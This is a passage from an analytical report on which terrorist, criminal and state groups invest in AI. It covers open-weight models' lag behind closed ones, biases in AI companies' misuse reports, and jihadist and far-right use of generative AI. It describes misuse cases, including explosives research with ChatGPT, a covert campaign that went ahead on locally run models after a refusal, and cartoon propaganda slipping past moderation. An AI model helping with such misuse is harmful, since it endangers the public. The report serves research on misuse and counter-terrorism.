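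The model also implies that the investments that reveal frustration will change as AI gets cheaper. If free software and easier products cut the cost of running an AI unit from 0.4 to 0.1, then 80 percent of the thriving groups and all the failing groups would have one. Evidence of frustration would then have to come from investment in something more expensive. The calculation leaves out adoption capacity, and a lack of it would stop many of the most desperate groups from investing in the costlier tools.

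Ordinary cybercriminals already seem to weigh effort against reward in this way, according to the security writer Adrian Sanabria in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (2026). He sees good evidence that they use AI where it works well, such as for polishing scam messages, but little sign that they routinely use it to find new software flaws. His best guess is that they still earn enough from the old ones. His rule of thumb is that attackers won't do extra work unless something forces them to, though he expects them to adopt AI very quickly if it can do the whole job. So a group whose methods are failing might invest in AI today, while others might adopt it later, when it is easier to use.

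### Access, legitimacy and fear of surveillance

One reply to the technology view is that AI isn't common everywhere. Glazzard and his colleagues note that in 2025, 13 percent of people in Chad and under 20 percent in Mozambique used the internet, and that both countries face severe terrorist threats. Most people there can't use even a free chatbot.

National averages for internet access may be a poor guide to armed groups. A group needs only a few members with a connection, and it can station them where there is a signal. Boko Haram's AI units, for example, reportedly answered questions for lower-ranking members. Where every member has a smartphone, AI use is likely to be casual and scattered, but where few do, it may have to go through such a unit, which an outside observer would count as investment.

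Other groups have access to AI but hesitate to use it. Stephane Baele and Lewys Brace, whose work the Coventry team draws on, describe a "legitimacy hazard", in which supporters think less of a group for relying on AI, and "authenticity depletion", in which its material starts to look fake. The Coventry researchers find the two hard to tell apart, but expect them to matter most for jihadists, who prize canonical religious texts and are unlikely to accept that an algorithm can speak for God. A neo-Nazi channel that posts jokes and memes risks much less by using AI.

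Fear of surveillance works in a similar way. Being hard to detect counts in a tool's favor on both lists, but how safe a chatbot feels depends on who is using it and what they ask. A lone fraudster might accept a risk that would deter a cell planning an attack.

The technology view has a deeper weakness, because whether a tool is "accessible", "simple to use" or "safe" depends on the user as well as the tool. The Coventry researchers accept this in their version of affordance theory, which holds that what a tool offers comes out of the interaction between the tool and the people using it. Applying the list of properties to a group therefore requires information about its skills, beliefs and enemies, which the other three views were trying to supply. CSIS also advises analysts to avoid technological determinism, because extremist violence grows out of grievances, conflicts and calculations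 that AI doesn't replace.

The Coventry team mentions another possible reason for low uptake, from an unpublished 2026 paper by the Norwegian scholar Thomas Hegghammer. He observes that jihadists don't appear to be using generative AI and attributes this to a lack of operational need. His observation is hard to reconcile with what former Boko Haram members have told researchers. His explanation, if it holds for other groups, supports the frustration view, because it means that a free, easy-to-use tool can go unused until somebody has a problem it would solve.

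### How long the strongest models stay out of reach

The companies with the strongest AI models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, keep their models' weights (the numbers that make a model work) on their own computers, so they can monitor and ban users. Other developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can then download, modify and run a copy. The UK's AI Security Institute points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that a developer can't withdraw a model or reliably enforce safeguards once its weights are public. The time it takes open models to catch up with closed ones is therefore a rough measure of how long restricting access works.

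The most recent estimate for hacking is from October 2026, when Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI, estimated that the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind closed models. In July, AISI had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The four-month figure came from tests of particular skills, and the seven-month figure from simulated attacks on whole networks that nobody was defending. The two organisations tested different models in different ways, so the numbers don't show that the gap has grown since July.

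In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and gave access only to trusted defenders. Five months later, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that comparably capable models had arrived. Z.ai also restricted GLM-5.3 at first. In mid-August only selected security partners had access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), but by late September Z.ai had released the model.

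For general ability, the gap may be shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared scores on 3 December and found the leading open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind. He notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. An older analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, put open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on tests with secret questions, perhaps because developers can train a model towards questions they have seen.

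These gaps measure what a model can do, but a group also needs hardware to run it, which is expensive for the largest open models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier models within a year. A group that doesn't want to wait can pay someone else to run a larger model. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro cost $2 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Money is hardly an obstacle at those prices, but the group gives up some secrecy.

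How much a delay in getting the newest AI model matters depends on the task. Last year's model is good enough to translate a sermon or draft a fake charity appeal, so restricting the newest one doesn't hinder that work. A six-month delay may matter a great deal for hacking a well-defended network, because defenders can use the time to fix their systems. Most groups can wait for the tools to reach them. A group that spends heavily to get a tool in June that anyone could download in December must have some reason to hurry, and frustration is one possibility.

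## How reports of AI misuse can test the four views

Most of what outsiders know about malicious AI use comes from misuse reports, in which a company, usually the model's developer, describes what malicious users did with the model. Police forces, UN monitors, prosecutors and the groups themselves supply most of the rest. All of these sources choose what to publish for their own reasons, and their choices affect which groups appear to use AI.

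### Who chooses the cases

An AI company can see what its customers type, and it decides which accounts to investigate, ban and write about. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says that it picked the most notable and novel cases and that they aren't typical. The cases fall into seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation (training a model on another model's answers). Terrorism isn't one of them, so a jihadist group that used Claude to translate sermons might not appear in the report even if Anthropic had banned it. Choosing novel cases also makes malicious users look more inventive than they are.

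Anthropic's staff have also published a larger and less selective set of cases. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They included only accounts with enough detail to classify, and gave each a risk score. The share at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though they say better detection may explain part of the rise. They anonymised the data, so outsiders can't link an account to a group or find out whether that group was frustrated.

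OpenAI's October 2026 case studies, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, describe one Russian and one Iranian influence operation. Its June report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, describes two sets of accounts that probably originated in China, one of which spread the claim that data centres were raising families' electricity bills. OpenAI depends on data centres and describes countering authoritarian regimes and their proxies as part of its mission. The cases may be entirely accurate, but a company with those interests is likely to write more about foreign governments than about, say, a small far-right cell.

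Google can see beyond its own model because its subsidiary Mandiant investigates break-ins for clients. The November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also covers tools that Google doesn't make, and the May edition (2026) drew on Mandiant's investigations, activity in Google's Gemini models and the group's own research. In one case in the May edition, the researchers had high confidence, based on the style of the code, that criminals had used AI to find and exploit an unknown software flaw, although they didn't think the criminals had used Gemini. Such evidence can show that somebody used AI, but it is little help in estimating how much they spent on it.

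Microsoft reports on hackers and fraudsters that its security staff find in its own products and on customers' networks. Its cases can overlap with those of other companies. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation that it links to the group known as Midnight Blizzard, and notes that Microsoft had written about one of the methods in July under a different name. Anyone who counts reports instead of groups may count the same hackers twice.

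Outside the companies' own reports, governments largely decide which cases become known. The UN team that monitors al-Qaida and the Islamic State relies mainly on what member states tell it, and Europol's yearly terrorism report relies on what EU governments submit. A government may hold back a case to protect an informant, or publicise one to justify a new law. Prosecutors decide whom to charge and which chat logs to quote in court files, usually the ones that help prove intent. These files often contain names and exact dates, which company reports seldom include, but they cover only people the police have caught.

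A group's media office controls what the group publishes, and it may exaggerate the group's use of AI to impress supporters or hide it so that the group's videos still look authentic. These publications are therefore a good guide to what a group wants people to admire but not to what it does.

### Working out who the user is

Investigators usually have to infer who is behind an account. The February 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* linked one set of accounts to mainland China because the users wrote in Chinese and worked mainland business hours. The users claimed to work for a Hong Kong firm but wrote in the simplified characters typical of the mainland. In another case, a few workers at a scam centre in Cambodia identified themselves by giving their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice.

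Clues like these can point to a country or a trade, but they rarely identify a particular organisation and almost never reveal a motive. OpenAI's estimates of impact are also uncertain. The Cambodian scammers' own messages suggested they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify this. OpenAI also says its evidence is too fragmentary to compare scams reliably.

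The skill shown in an attack also used to help identify who was behind it. Anthropic says it is no longer a reliable guide, because AI now lets individuals run campaigns that recently needed many skilled people. This is a particular problem for testing the view that resources and contacts decide which groups invest in AI. If an analyst judges a group's skill by its AI-assisted attacks, almost every group that uses AI will look capable, and the view will seem right. The analyst needs evidence of the group's skill from before it had AI.

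### Predictions on which the views differ

The table uses the five-step scale of involvement: no use of AI (step 1), casual use of public tools (step 2), guides or training for members (step 3), dedicated staff or purpose-built tools (step 4), and operations that depend on AI (step 5).

| View | Who invests | When | How visibly | At which step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing groups innovate most | Groups below their expectations that can still pay for experiments | Soon after results drop | Quietly, on the task that is going badly | Mainly step 4; almost no difference at step 2 |
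| Prestige-seeking groups innovate most | Groups whose leaders already praised new technology, or that face a rival | Before the tool is common, or just after a rival shows one off | Publicly, even if the tool adds little | Steps 3 and 4, with more publicity than use |
| Resources and contacts decide | Groups with steady income, skilled members or an ally that uses AI | After an ally, sponsor or recruit brings the skill | Without publicity, but with traces such as payments and trainers | Steps 4 and 5 |
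| The technology matters more than the group | Almost any group with internet access | When the tool becomes cheap and simple, at about the same time everywhere | As little as with any other software | Step 2 first, then higher steps as costs fall |

Casual use of AI no longer helps to choose between the views. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reported in 2026 that John Hultquist, the Google group's chief analyst, believes "all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". He was talking about hackers, and some extremist groups may lag behind, but a test that counts chatbot users will include most groups.

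The views differ more clearly in their predictions about which tasks groups will use AI for. A failing group should apply AI to whatever is going wrong, and a prestige-seeking group to whatever its audience will see. If cost and ease matter most, groups of every kind should start with the tasks that AI does best, such as translation.

The views also differ on how success affects a group's investment in AI. Under the frustration view, a group that starts succeeding should lose interest in further experiments. If resources determine investment, its spending on AI should rise with its income. A researcher could check this in a ransomware crew whose earnings recover after a bad year, and the result would be more useful than another example of a struggling group that bought an AI tool.

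Comparing when many groups started using AI would also help test the views. If the technology drives adoption, groups should start soon after a release or a price cut, whatever their situation. If frustration drives it, each group should start after its own setbacks, so the start dates should be scattered.

Many real cases will fit all four views. For example, an insurgency that keeps losing its online channels, craves attention and already pays a media team might adopt a cheap video generator. All four views would have predicted this, so the case doesn't favor any of them.

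### Measuring frustration before adoption

Almost any group that adopts AI has had an earlier setback that seems to explain the adoption. A fair test therefore needs evidence of frustration that dates from before the group adopted AI and comes from a different source than the evidence of AI use. A misuse report that describes a gang as "turning to AI after heavy losses" meets neither condition, because one writer described both the losses and the AI use, already knowing that the gang had adopted AI.

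The rule is hard to apply because companies usually know when they banned an account but not when the group first used AI. For example, a company might ban a ransomware crew in June 2026 and have logs of the crew going back only to March, but the crew may have used another company's model before then. A cautious analyst would judge the crew's frustration by the share of victims who paid in 2025 and would ignore even a steep fall in that share in April 2026.

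Groups that never adopted AI also need a reference date for comparison, so the analyst should score every group on its 2025 results, including those with no known AI use. For the rival views, a leader's enthusiasm for technology, an alliance with an AI user or a skilled recruit likewise counts only if someone recorded it before the adoption date.

### When some users are easier to catch

Even with careful dating, the cases that reach the public may be a lopsided sample of the groups that use AI. Reporting bias is the distortion that arises because some users are more likely than others to be caught and named. It can be large:

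reported users = number of groups × share that use AI × share of users reported

Suppose 30 of 100 frustrated groups use AI, and so do 30 of 100 other groups. If publishers report 40% of the frustrated groups that use AI but only 10% of the others that do, the public sees 12 frustrated groups using AI and 3 others. Frustrated groups then appear four times as likely to use AI, entirely because of reporting bias.

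Frustrated groups might well be easier to catch. Police are often investigating a group in decline, making arrests, seizing phones and talking to defectors. Investigators at AI companies may also know its name.

The bias can also hide a real effect. Suppose frustration doubles AI use from 20% to 40%, but frustrated groups have learned to hide, so publishers report only 10% of those that use AI, compared with 20% of the AI users among other groups. Each set of 100 groups then produces four public cases.

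Adding more cases from the same publishers won't remove this bias, because it affects every case. Comparing groups that investigators reached in the same way would help. For instance, if police search every phone they seize, researchers can compare the share of phones with AI tools between frustrated groups and others. This still leaves out groups the police never raid, but among raided groups it avoids the bias from companies choosing whom to write about.

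Changes over time have the same problem. When a company gets better at detecting one kind of misuse, the groups responsible for it will seem to have just started using AI.

### Groups that the reports miss

Misuse reports don't list the groups that haven't adopted AI. All 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues analysed belonged to AI users. Among them, technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the risk score (0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). This is evidence about what people do once they have AI, but it can't show whether skill affects who adopts it. To find out, researchers would have to draw up a list of groups first, as Horowitz did for suicide bombing, and then look for AI use in each. Even then, a group with no reported use may be using AI undetected.

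Companies also can't see what people do with models they download and run themselves. In February, OpenAI described an individual linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The user's later status reports suggested the campaign had gone ahead anyway, as part of a programme with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run Chinese models. OpenAI learned this because the user had asked ChatGPT to edit the status reports, and the programme might otherwise have stayed out of public view.

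Running one's own model takes money and skill, so AI companies may see the least of the actors that have invested most in AI. Resellers make other users hard to identify. Google's researchers describe services that offer malicious users anonymous access to leading models. If frustrated groups use free chatbots while richer ones build their own systems, misuse reports will make frustration look more important than it is.

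A banned account also doesn't show how much an operation relied on AI. The Russian operation in OpenAI's October edition ran a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Much of what the centre published was the staff's own research and not AI-generated, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), so most of the investment may have gone into people.

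Some of the users in these reports are individuals with no known organisation. Anthropic's cases include politically motivated individuals, and the company refers to many of the hackers by code numbers. An unnamed person has no published goals, membership figures or past results, so nobody can measure their aspiration gap. Classifying such people as "not frustrated" would be a guess, and leaving them out would exclude a growing part of the problem.

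Finally, there are few groups of any one type. Suppose a researcher finds eight comparable jihadist groups, four frustrated and four not, and three of the frustrated groups and one of the others have AI units. This would only weakly support the frustration view, because if the four units were spread among the groups at random, the frustrated groups would still have at least three of them 24% of the time. Adding criminal crews and government hackers would give a bigger sample, but failure means something different to each type of group.

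### How well anyone can forecast innovation

Nobody appears to have tested a forecast of which malicious groups will invest in AI. The closest work, *Predicting Novel Terrorism* (Lampe, Herschinger and colleagues, 2024), examined whether press coverage of a group could give early warning of a new kind of attack. It counted an attack as novel if its combination of weapon, method, type of target and country had not occurred since 1970. By that standard, 3,111 of the 93,110 attacks between 2005 and 2016 (about 3%) were novel.

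The researchers then matched attacks by known groups with 2.2 million newspaper articles and used software to measure each article's emotional tone. Groups whose coverage contained more angry or sad words were more likely to carry out a novel attack later. An increase of one percentage point in the share of sad words was associated with 1.8 times the risk. But that share averaged only 0.22%, with a standard deviation of 0.18 percentage points, so a full point is more than five standard deviations. Typical differences between groups would change the forecast much less.

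The bigger weakness is that the researchers tried to predict whether the group would ever carry out a novel attack later in the period, which happened after 84% of the attacks they analysed at this stage. Always predicting yes would therefore have been right 84% of the time. They also didn't test the method on attacks kept out of the analysis, the usual way to check whether a forecast works on new cases. The method also needs a known perpetrator, which more than half of the attacks lacked.

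The method has further limits for AI. It tracks what is new to a country, but an armed group may be adopting something its neighbours already use, and it would miss propaganda and fraud. Coverage also reflects how journalists feel about a group, which doesn't show whether its leaders think they are failing. The experts Rasmussen and Hafez convened in 2010 were already pessimistic because most warning signs had been clear only in hindsight.

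Investment in AI is probably rare, which would make it hard to forecast from frustration. Suppose that 10 of 100 groups will invest, and that a frustration test flags 7 of them along with 36 of the other 90. Only 7 of the 43 flagged groups, or 16%, are investors. The test is right about 61 of the 100 groups. A forecast that no group will invest would be right about 90, but it would identify none of the investors.

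So the share of right answers is a bad way to judge such a test. A group has a 10% chance of being an investor before the test, 16% if the test flags it, and about 5% (3 of 57) if it doesn't. An analyst with time to study 43 groups would find 7 investors by following the flags and about 4 by picking groups at random.

The flags are useful for deciding where to look first. An agency could translate the flagged groups' publications sooner, ask their defectors about AI, or ask companies to check for accounts linked to them. These steps are cheap, and a mistake does little damage. But five out of six flags would be wrong, so they would be a poor basis for harsher steps, such as cutting off a suspected front organisation's access to software.

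Combining the views might make the forecast more accurate. Suppose the analyst keeps a flag only if the group also has a steady income or an ally that already uses AI. If this leaves 6 of the 7 investors but only 12 of the 36 others, a third of the groups still flagged would be investors. These numbers are also invented, and real ones would have to come from groups that the analyst hadn't used to design the test.

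Using the forecast would also bias the evidence. If analysts look hardest at frustrated groups, they will find more AI there, and the next year's reports will appear to confirm that frustration predicts investment. An agency that can study 30 groups might choose 20 by their flags and 10 at random from the whole list. The random 10 would probably include only one group that invests in AI, but over several years they would show whether the flags predict investment.

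## AI use by jihadist and far-right groups

The Islamic State and al-Qaida come closest to a controlled comparison. The Islamic State began as al-Qaida's branch in Iraq, and the two movements still share most of their theology and many of their enemies. They can use the same AI tools, and neither objects to technology in itself. ICSR explains that Salafi-jihadist writers condemn innovation in religion as heresy but treat machines as neutral, so owning a phone designed by unbelievers does not reflect on a person's faith. If one movement has adopted AI more eagerly than the other, the reason is probably a difference in their circumstances or habits.

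### How the two movements were doing

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so a fair measure of frustration has to start before then. By that point, the Islamic State had failed more obviously than al-Qaida. Garofalo (2026), in *25 Years After 9/11*, dates its territorial project to 2014–2019 and says that the loss of Mosul, Raqqa and finally Baghouz destroyed it. Al-Qaida lost its leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, in the summer of 2022, but it had never tied its reputation to one territory. According to RSIS's *Al-Qaeda’s Evolution*, it had already become a network of affiliates that mostly ran their own operations.

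Al-Qaida's affiliates have since done well. In July 2025 the UN Monitoring Team's *Thirty-sixth report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2025) recorded that JNIM in the Sahel and al-Shabaab in Somalia were still gaining territory. The team's *Thirty-seventh report* (2026) described JNIM as still expanding the following February. According to FDD's *The UN Monitoring Team’s latest report* (2026), the next report traced a $50 million ransom from JNIM to al-Qaida's senior leaders. The report also judged that the Islamic State had weakened after losing two deputy leaders. One of them, Abu Bakr al-Mainuki, died in May 2026, according to Chu Hai College's *The UN Thirty-eighth Report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team*.

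The Islamic State's Khorasan branch, in Afghanistan and Pakistan, is an exception to the group's decline. Broekaert and Clarke call it one of the branches most active in attacks outside their own regions. Its best-known attack killed more than 130 people at a concert hall outside Moscow in March 2024.

Under the frustration view, the Islamic State as a whole should want AI more than al-Qaida does, but its Khorasan branch should be one of its less eager parts.

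### How the Islamic State took up AI

Broekaert and Clarke studied the use of AI in the Islamic State's official media, its unofficial outlets and its supporters' chat rooms. They date the first experiments to about 2023, when supporters began posting AI-generated images. In August of that year the Qimam Electronic Foundation, an unofficial outlet that gives technical advice, published an article on using ChatGPT safely. The article took no position on whether Islam permits the tool, a question an unofficial outlet would have had no authority to decide.

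The Soufan Center's *Terrorist Groups Looking to AI to Enhance Propaganda and Recruitment Efforts* (2024) attributes what seems to be the same guide to the Islamic State itself. Who wrote it matters because a guide written by volunteers doesn't show that any leader put money or staff into AI.

After the Moscow attack, a supporter circulated a video bletin in which a synthetic newsreader reported the killings. Other supporters argued about whether to use tools trained on unbelievers' data. In later videos they blurred the newsreader's face, apparently because of a religious prohibition on images of living beings. Similar bulletins about attacks in Afghanistan followed in May 2024. Broekaert and Clarke attribute these to a supporter of the Khorasan branch, but an article they cite from the news site The Khorasan Diary attributes them to the branch itself.

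In June 2025 the branch's magazine, *Voice of Khorasan*, described AI as *fard al-'ayn*, a duty that falls on every individual Muslim. Jihadist ideologues often use the same category for the duty to fight when Muslims come under attack. The publisher soon said it had used the term by mistake, and some researchers think that ridicule from other jihadist groups forced the retraction. But the publisher kept the rest of the article, and the next issue carried another bulletin on AI.

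The statement was strong, but the investment was small. The suggested uses included ideas for a modest fashion business, and the magazine didn't discuss using AI for attacks. Broekaert and Clarke ran the passage urging readers to adopt AI through a detection tool, which classified all of it as machine-written, though such tools make mistakes.

The branch may have made a more serious commitment two years earlier, in 2023, when it issued "AI-powered courses to train propagandists", according to GNET (2025). Broekaert and Clarke instead treat the 2025 magazine as the first AI guidance from any branch, and describe earlier classes as lessons in content design that will probably cover AI in future. Both sources may be describing the same classes, since a course made with AI need not be about AI. If GNET is right, the branch was training people before the Moscow attack, so the attack's success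 can't have prompted its interest in AI.

Broekaert and Clarke see a pattern in which supporters try a new technology first and the organisation later endorses it through its propaganda. By contrast, several scholars covered in ICSR's review of earlier research think hierarchical groups, especially Salafi-jihadist ones, rarely innovate unless their leaders push for it. Both views could be right about different technologies, since leaders control the workshop and budget that a drone programme needs, while anyone with a phone can make a synthetic newsreader.

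### Al-Qaida's slower debate

The terrorism scholar Sara Harmouch compared jihadist and far-right propaganda, guides and strategic writing in a 2026 article that Asia Times republished. She found that both movements' affiliates and supporters use AI for much the same purposes: propaganda, recruitment, security and planning.

Supporters of al-Qaida and the Islamic State also started using AI at about the same time. Both were circulating images that were probably AI-generated in 2023, and by February 2024 GNET (2024) was analysing AI-made content from both. In 2024 the Al-Malahem Electronic Army, an outlet with links to al-Qaida, published a guide called "Amazing Ways to Use AI-Powered Chatbots". The Islamic State's unofficial guide came out five to sixteen months earlier, depending on when in 2024 the Al-Malahem guide appeared, which is a short lead for a movement that is supposed to be far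 more eager for new methods.

The larger difference between al-Qaida and Islamic State is in what they and their supporters write about AI. During 2025 the Anaziat Foundation, a pro-al-Qaida publisher, released six instalments of "Jurisprudence of War", a series of Western strategic writing translated into Arabic. The texts discuss whether AI changes the nature of war and whether better technology can defeat a more patient enemy. Harmouch says the series never takes a position against AI. She contrasts it with Islamic State material, which is mostly about how to use AI, how to guard against it and how to avoid falling behind.

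She attributes this to organisational culture. The Islamic State set out to hold a caliphate immediately, so it rewards members who produce visible effects quickly. Al-Qaida expects a war lasting generations, in which it only has to outlast its enemies.

Scholars described al-Qaida's patience and the Islamic State's taste for spectacle well before either group used AI, which gives this cultural explanation an advantage over most explanations based on frustration. But one publisher's choice of translations is a narrow basis for describing a whole movement. Culture also seems to explain the two movements' writing better than their actions, since Harmouch finds that they use AI in similar ways.

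A group's culture may affect how frustrated it becomes. Frustration depends on a group's aspiration level, and a movement that expects to wait decades will be less disappointed by a bad year. Al-Qaida's leaders could therefore lose as much as the Islamic State's and have a smaller aspiration gap. On this reading, the Islamic State is more frustrated because it promised more. But aspiration levels are supposed to fall after repeated disappointment. The Islamic State should therefore have begun to lower its expectations by 2023, four years after the caliphate fell, unless its leaders' public promises kept them high.

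### Al-Qaida's affiliates

The United Nations reported in July 2025 that al-Shabaab was using AI tools to translate its messages into several languages, according to Harmouch. The group was gaining territory at the time. Its use of AI can be explained without frustration, because AI translates well and inexpensively.

Analysts have suggested that JNIM uses open-source AI to help adapt its drones, but Harmouch calls the evidence indirect, and Broekaert and Clarke also want more of it. If the analysts are right, a group that is winning ground has invested in AI for combat. JNIM also has money. If resources determine which groups invest in AI, a group that can extract a $50 million ransom is more likely to set up a specialist AI unit than a struggling one. However, a share of the ransom went to al-Qaida's leaders, and JNIM's remaining income isn't public.

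In May 2026, India's National Investigation Agency filed charges over the car bombing that killed 11 people in Delhi in November 2025. It alleges that the cell was associated with al-Qaida's South Asian branch, and that an engineer working for it used ChatGPT and YouTube to research explosives. If the allegation is true, the cell was already skilled, and ChatGPT was one source among several. The charges, as Harmouch summarises them, don't show that al-Qaida's leaders had any say in its use. They are evidence of how one cell did its research, but weak evidence that al-Qaida has adopted AI.

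### Which view fits the two movements

The table places each group on the five-step scale, where step 2 is casual use of public tools and step 3 is guides or training for members.

| Group | AI use on record | Step | Its fortunes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islamic State's official media | Probably images and translation | 2 | Lost its last territory in 2019 and two deputy leaders by mid-2026 |
| Islamic State's unofficial outlets | Images, newsreaders, a security guide | 3 | Growing reach online |
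| Khorasan branch | Magazine guidance, possibly courses | 3 | Rising in attacks abroad |
| Pro-al-Qaida outlets | Images, workshops, a chatbot guide | 3 | Central leadership marginal, affiliates gaining |
| Al-Shabaab | Translation | 2 | Gaining territory |
| JNIM | Possible help with drones | Unclear | Gaining territory and money |
| Delhi cell | Alleged research | 2 | Unknown |

Groups that were gaining ground and groups that were losing it are at the same steps. This weakens the frustration view but does not refute it, because the view predicts a difference only where using AI takes resources, mainly at step 4. The clearest jihadist cases at step 4 are the AI units that former Boko Haram members described in both of its factions, one of which has Islamic State backing. The factions are rivals, so competition or copying could explain why both set up a unit.

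The Khorasan branch is the strongest evidence against the view that frustration predicts investment in AI. It was the most insistent on AI of any Islamic State branch, and it had recently carried out the group's deadliest attack in years. A defender of the frustration view could reply that the branch was doing well abroad but badly at home in Afghanistan, where its enemies, the Taliban, govern. That is a fair point about the branch's goals, but testing it would require a record of how the branch saw its prospects before 2023.

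Prestige-seeking explains the declaration of a religious duty quite well. The declaration was public, came from the branch with the glossiest magazine, and went far beyond anything the branch was known to do with AI. If the branch wanted to look advanced, the declaration backfired. The blurred newsreaders also fit this explanation, since supporters who wanted to impress people with AI still had to worry about looking impious.

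The view that the technology matters more than the group best explains ordinary use of AI. Both movements began using it in 2023, soon after good tools became free, and started with images and text, which those tools produce easily. RUSI's *Learning the Wrong Lessons* similarly notes that much of the new technology jihadist groups use, including AI, is cheap and readily accessible.

Official warnings are less useful than they sound for identifying which groups use AI. In *Remarks At a UN Security Council Briefing On Threats to International Peace*, delivered for the United States in August 2026, Bruce (2026) listed AI alongside satellite communications, drones and cryptocurrencies as technologies that terrorists increasingly exploit. A group could fit that description because it uses drones, even if it barely uses AI.

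The Islamic State's losses in 2026 offer a new test of whether frustration drives investment in AI. If it does, the group's central leadership should commit more people and money to AI over the next year or two. If threat rigidity is stronger, the leaders will concentrate on staying alive. Analysts could record their predictions now, before any captured documents show what the leaders did.

### Young supporters who ignore the organisation

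Popular accounts often explain the Islamic State's use of AI simply as a response to defeat. 404 Media's *The Islamic State Is Using AI to Resurrect Dead Leaders* says that the group renewed its focus on posting once it could no longer hold territory, and then started using AI. In *Engineering the Virtual Caliphate*, Tahir and Jadoon (2026) also say that the group turned to young people's online spaces after its defeat. Both accounts describe the Islamic State as a single actor that made a decision.

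However, the people who make the content may not be following orders. ISD's *Generation 'Slop Jihad'* (2026) studied low-quality AI-generated videos that glorify jihadists, such as clips showing attackers in the stands at a football match. Over six months, its researchers found 150 of these videos on TikTok, from 71 accounts, with more than 5.4 million views in total. They concluded that younger supporters disregard jihadist groups' guidance on using AI responsibly.

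ISD sorts the people behind the videos into three communities. Some support the Islamic State or al-Qaida and turn official propaganda into cartoons. Others belong to a fandom devoted to mass killers, called Total Christian Death, which celebrates attacks on Christians, often as revenge for attacks on Muslims. The rest are trolls who want attention. Many of these people have no organisation whose failures could frustrate them. They want to be seen, which resembles prestige-seeking, but the prestige goes to the person who posted the video rather than to a group.

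Losing its territory may still have contributed indirectly to the Islamic State's use of AI. ISD says that as key official outlets went silent, supporters' outlets kept the group's media going. It had counted 94 of these by February 2026 and more than 107 by September, though some of the increase may come from a longer search. Defeat weakened the leaders' control, and the people who took over happened to be young and comfortable with AI. In this case, failure leads to AI use without any leader deciding that the old methods have failed. An analyst looking for frustrated leaders would miss this, and would also miss that the supporters might have used AI even if the leaders had been successful.

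Another possibility is that supporters use AI to get round moderators, but the evidence is mixed. Ayad (2026), in *Coordinating Through Chaos*, examined 500 accounts, channels and websites between December 2025 and January 2026. He found supporters using AI to turn articles into audio, make newscasts and recreate dead ideologues on video. But their methods for exploiting gaps in moderation hadn't changed and still worked, and terrorist content from influencers was getting more engagement than ISD had recorded before. Several platforms had been cutting back moderation, so supporters were turning to AI while moderation was probably becoming less of an obstacle. However, ISD found that cartoon versions of official propaganda seem to evade moderation systems, for reasons it couldn't establish.

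AI doesn't obviously bring a bigger audience either. The 150 TikTok videos averaged about 36,000 views, while eight clips of official videos on one Bengali-language Facebook account in Ayad's study averaged about 45,000. One TikTok account's 25 cartoon versions of propaganda averaged about 5,500. The samples are small, hand-picked and from different platforms, so these averages don't prove that AI is useless, but they fit Broekaert and Clarke's judgement that there is little evidence so far of larger audiences or more recruits.

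Young supporters can still be dangerous. Ayad's *Teenage Terrorists and the Digital Ecosystem of the Islamic State* (2025) describes 11 teenagers whom police in France, Belgium and Switzerland arrested within one week in March 2024. They had met in a closed chat group and appeared to be plotting an attack on a music venue in Brussels. A theory about what the Islamic State's leaders want would not help much in predicting which tools such a group uses.

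ISD's *25 years after 9/11, al-Qaeda remains perennially online* (2026) found al-Qaida supporters' accounts marking the anniversary of the attacks with AI-generated versions of al-Zawahiri, seven months after Ayad described Islamic State supporters reviving their own dead ideologues. The two movements have copied each other's magazines for years, so al-Qaida's supporters may be imitating Islamic State's, but the same software was also available to everyone. Al-Qaida's supporters on social media have started using AI before its strategists have finished working out what they think about AI and the nature of war.

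### Far-right networks

Far-right extremists are likely to be more reluctant than jihadists to use commercial AI. Broekaert and Clarke cite a 2021 ICSR study, which found that Salafi-jihadists generally treat technology as neutral regardless of who makes it, while racially motivated extremists distrust technology companies and prefer their own grassroots tools. Some of them are interested in 3D-printed guns, which fits this description because a person who prints a gun at home doesn't have to trust a manufacturer.

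Distrust hasn't kept far-right extremists away from AI. The Soufan Center reports that the monitoring organisation Tech Against Terrorism found a guide to "memetic warfare" on a far-right message board, which included advice on making propaganda memes with AI. Broekaert and Clarke mention neo-Nazis who have used chatbots to plan attacks. Making a meme takes a few seconds, and people often use products from companies they dislike. A guide on a message board would put its readers at step 3 at most, and there may be no organisation behind it that invested anything.

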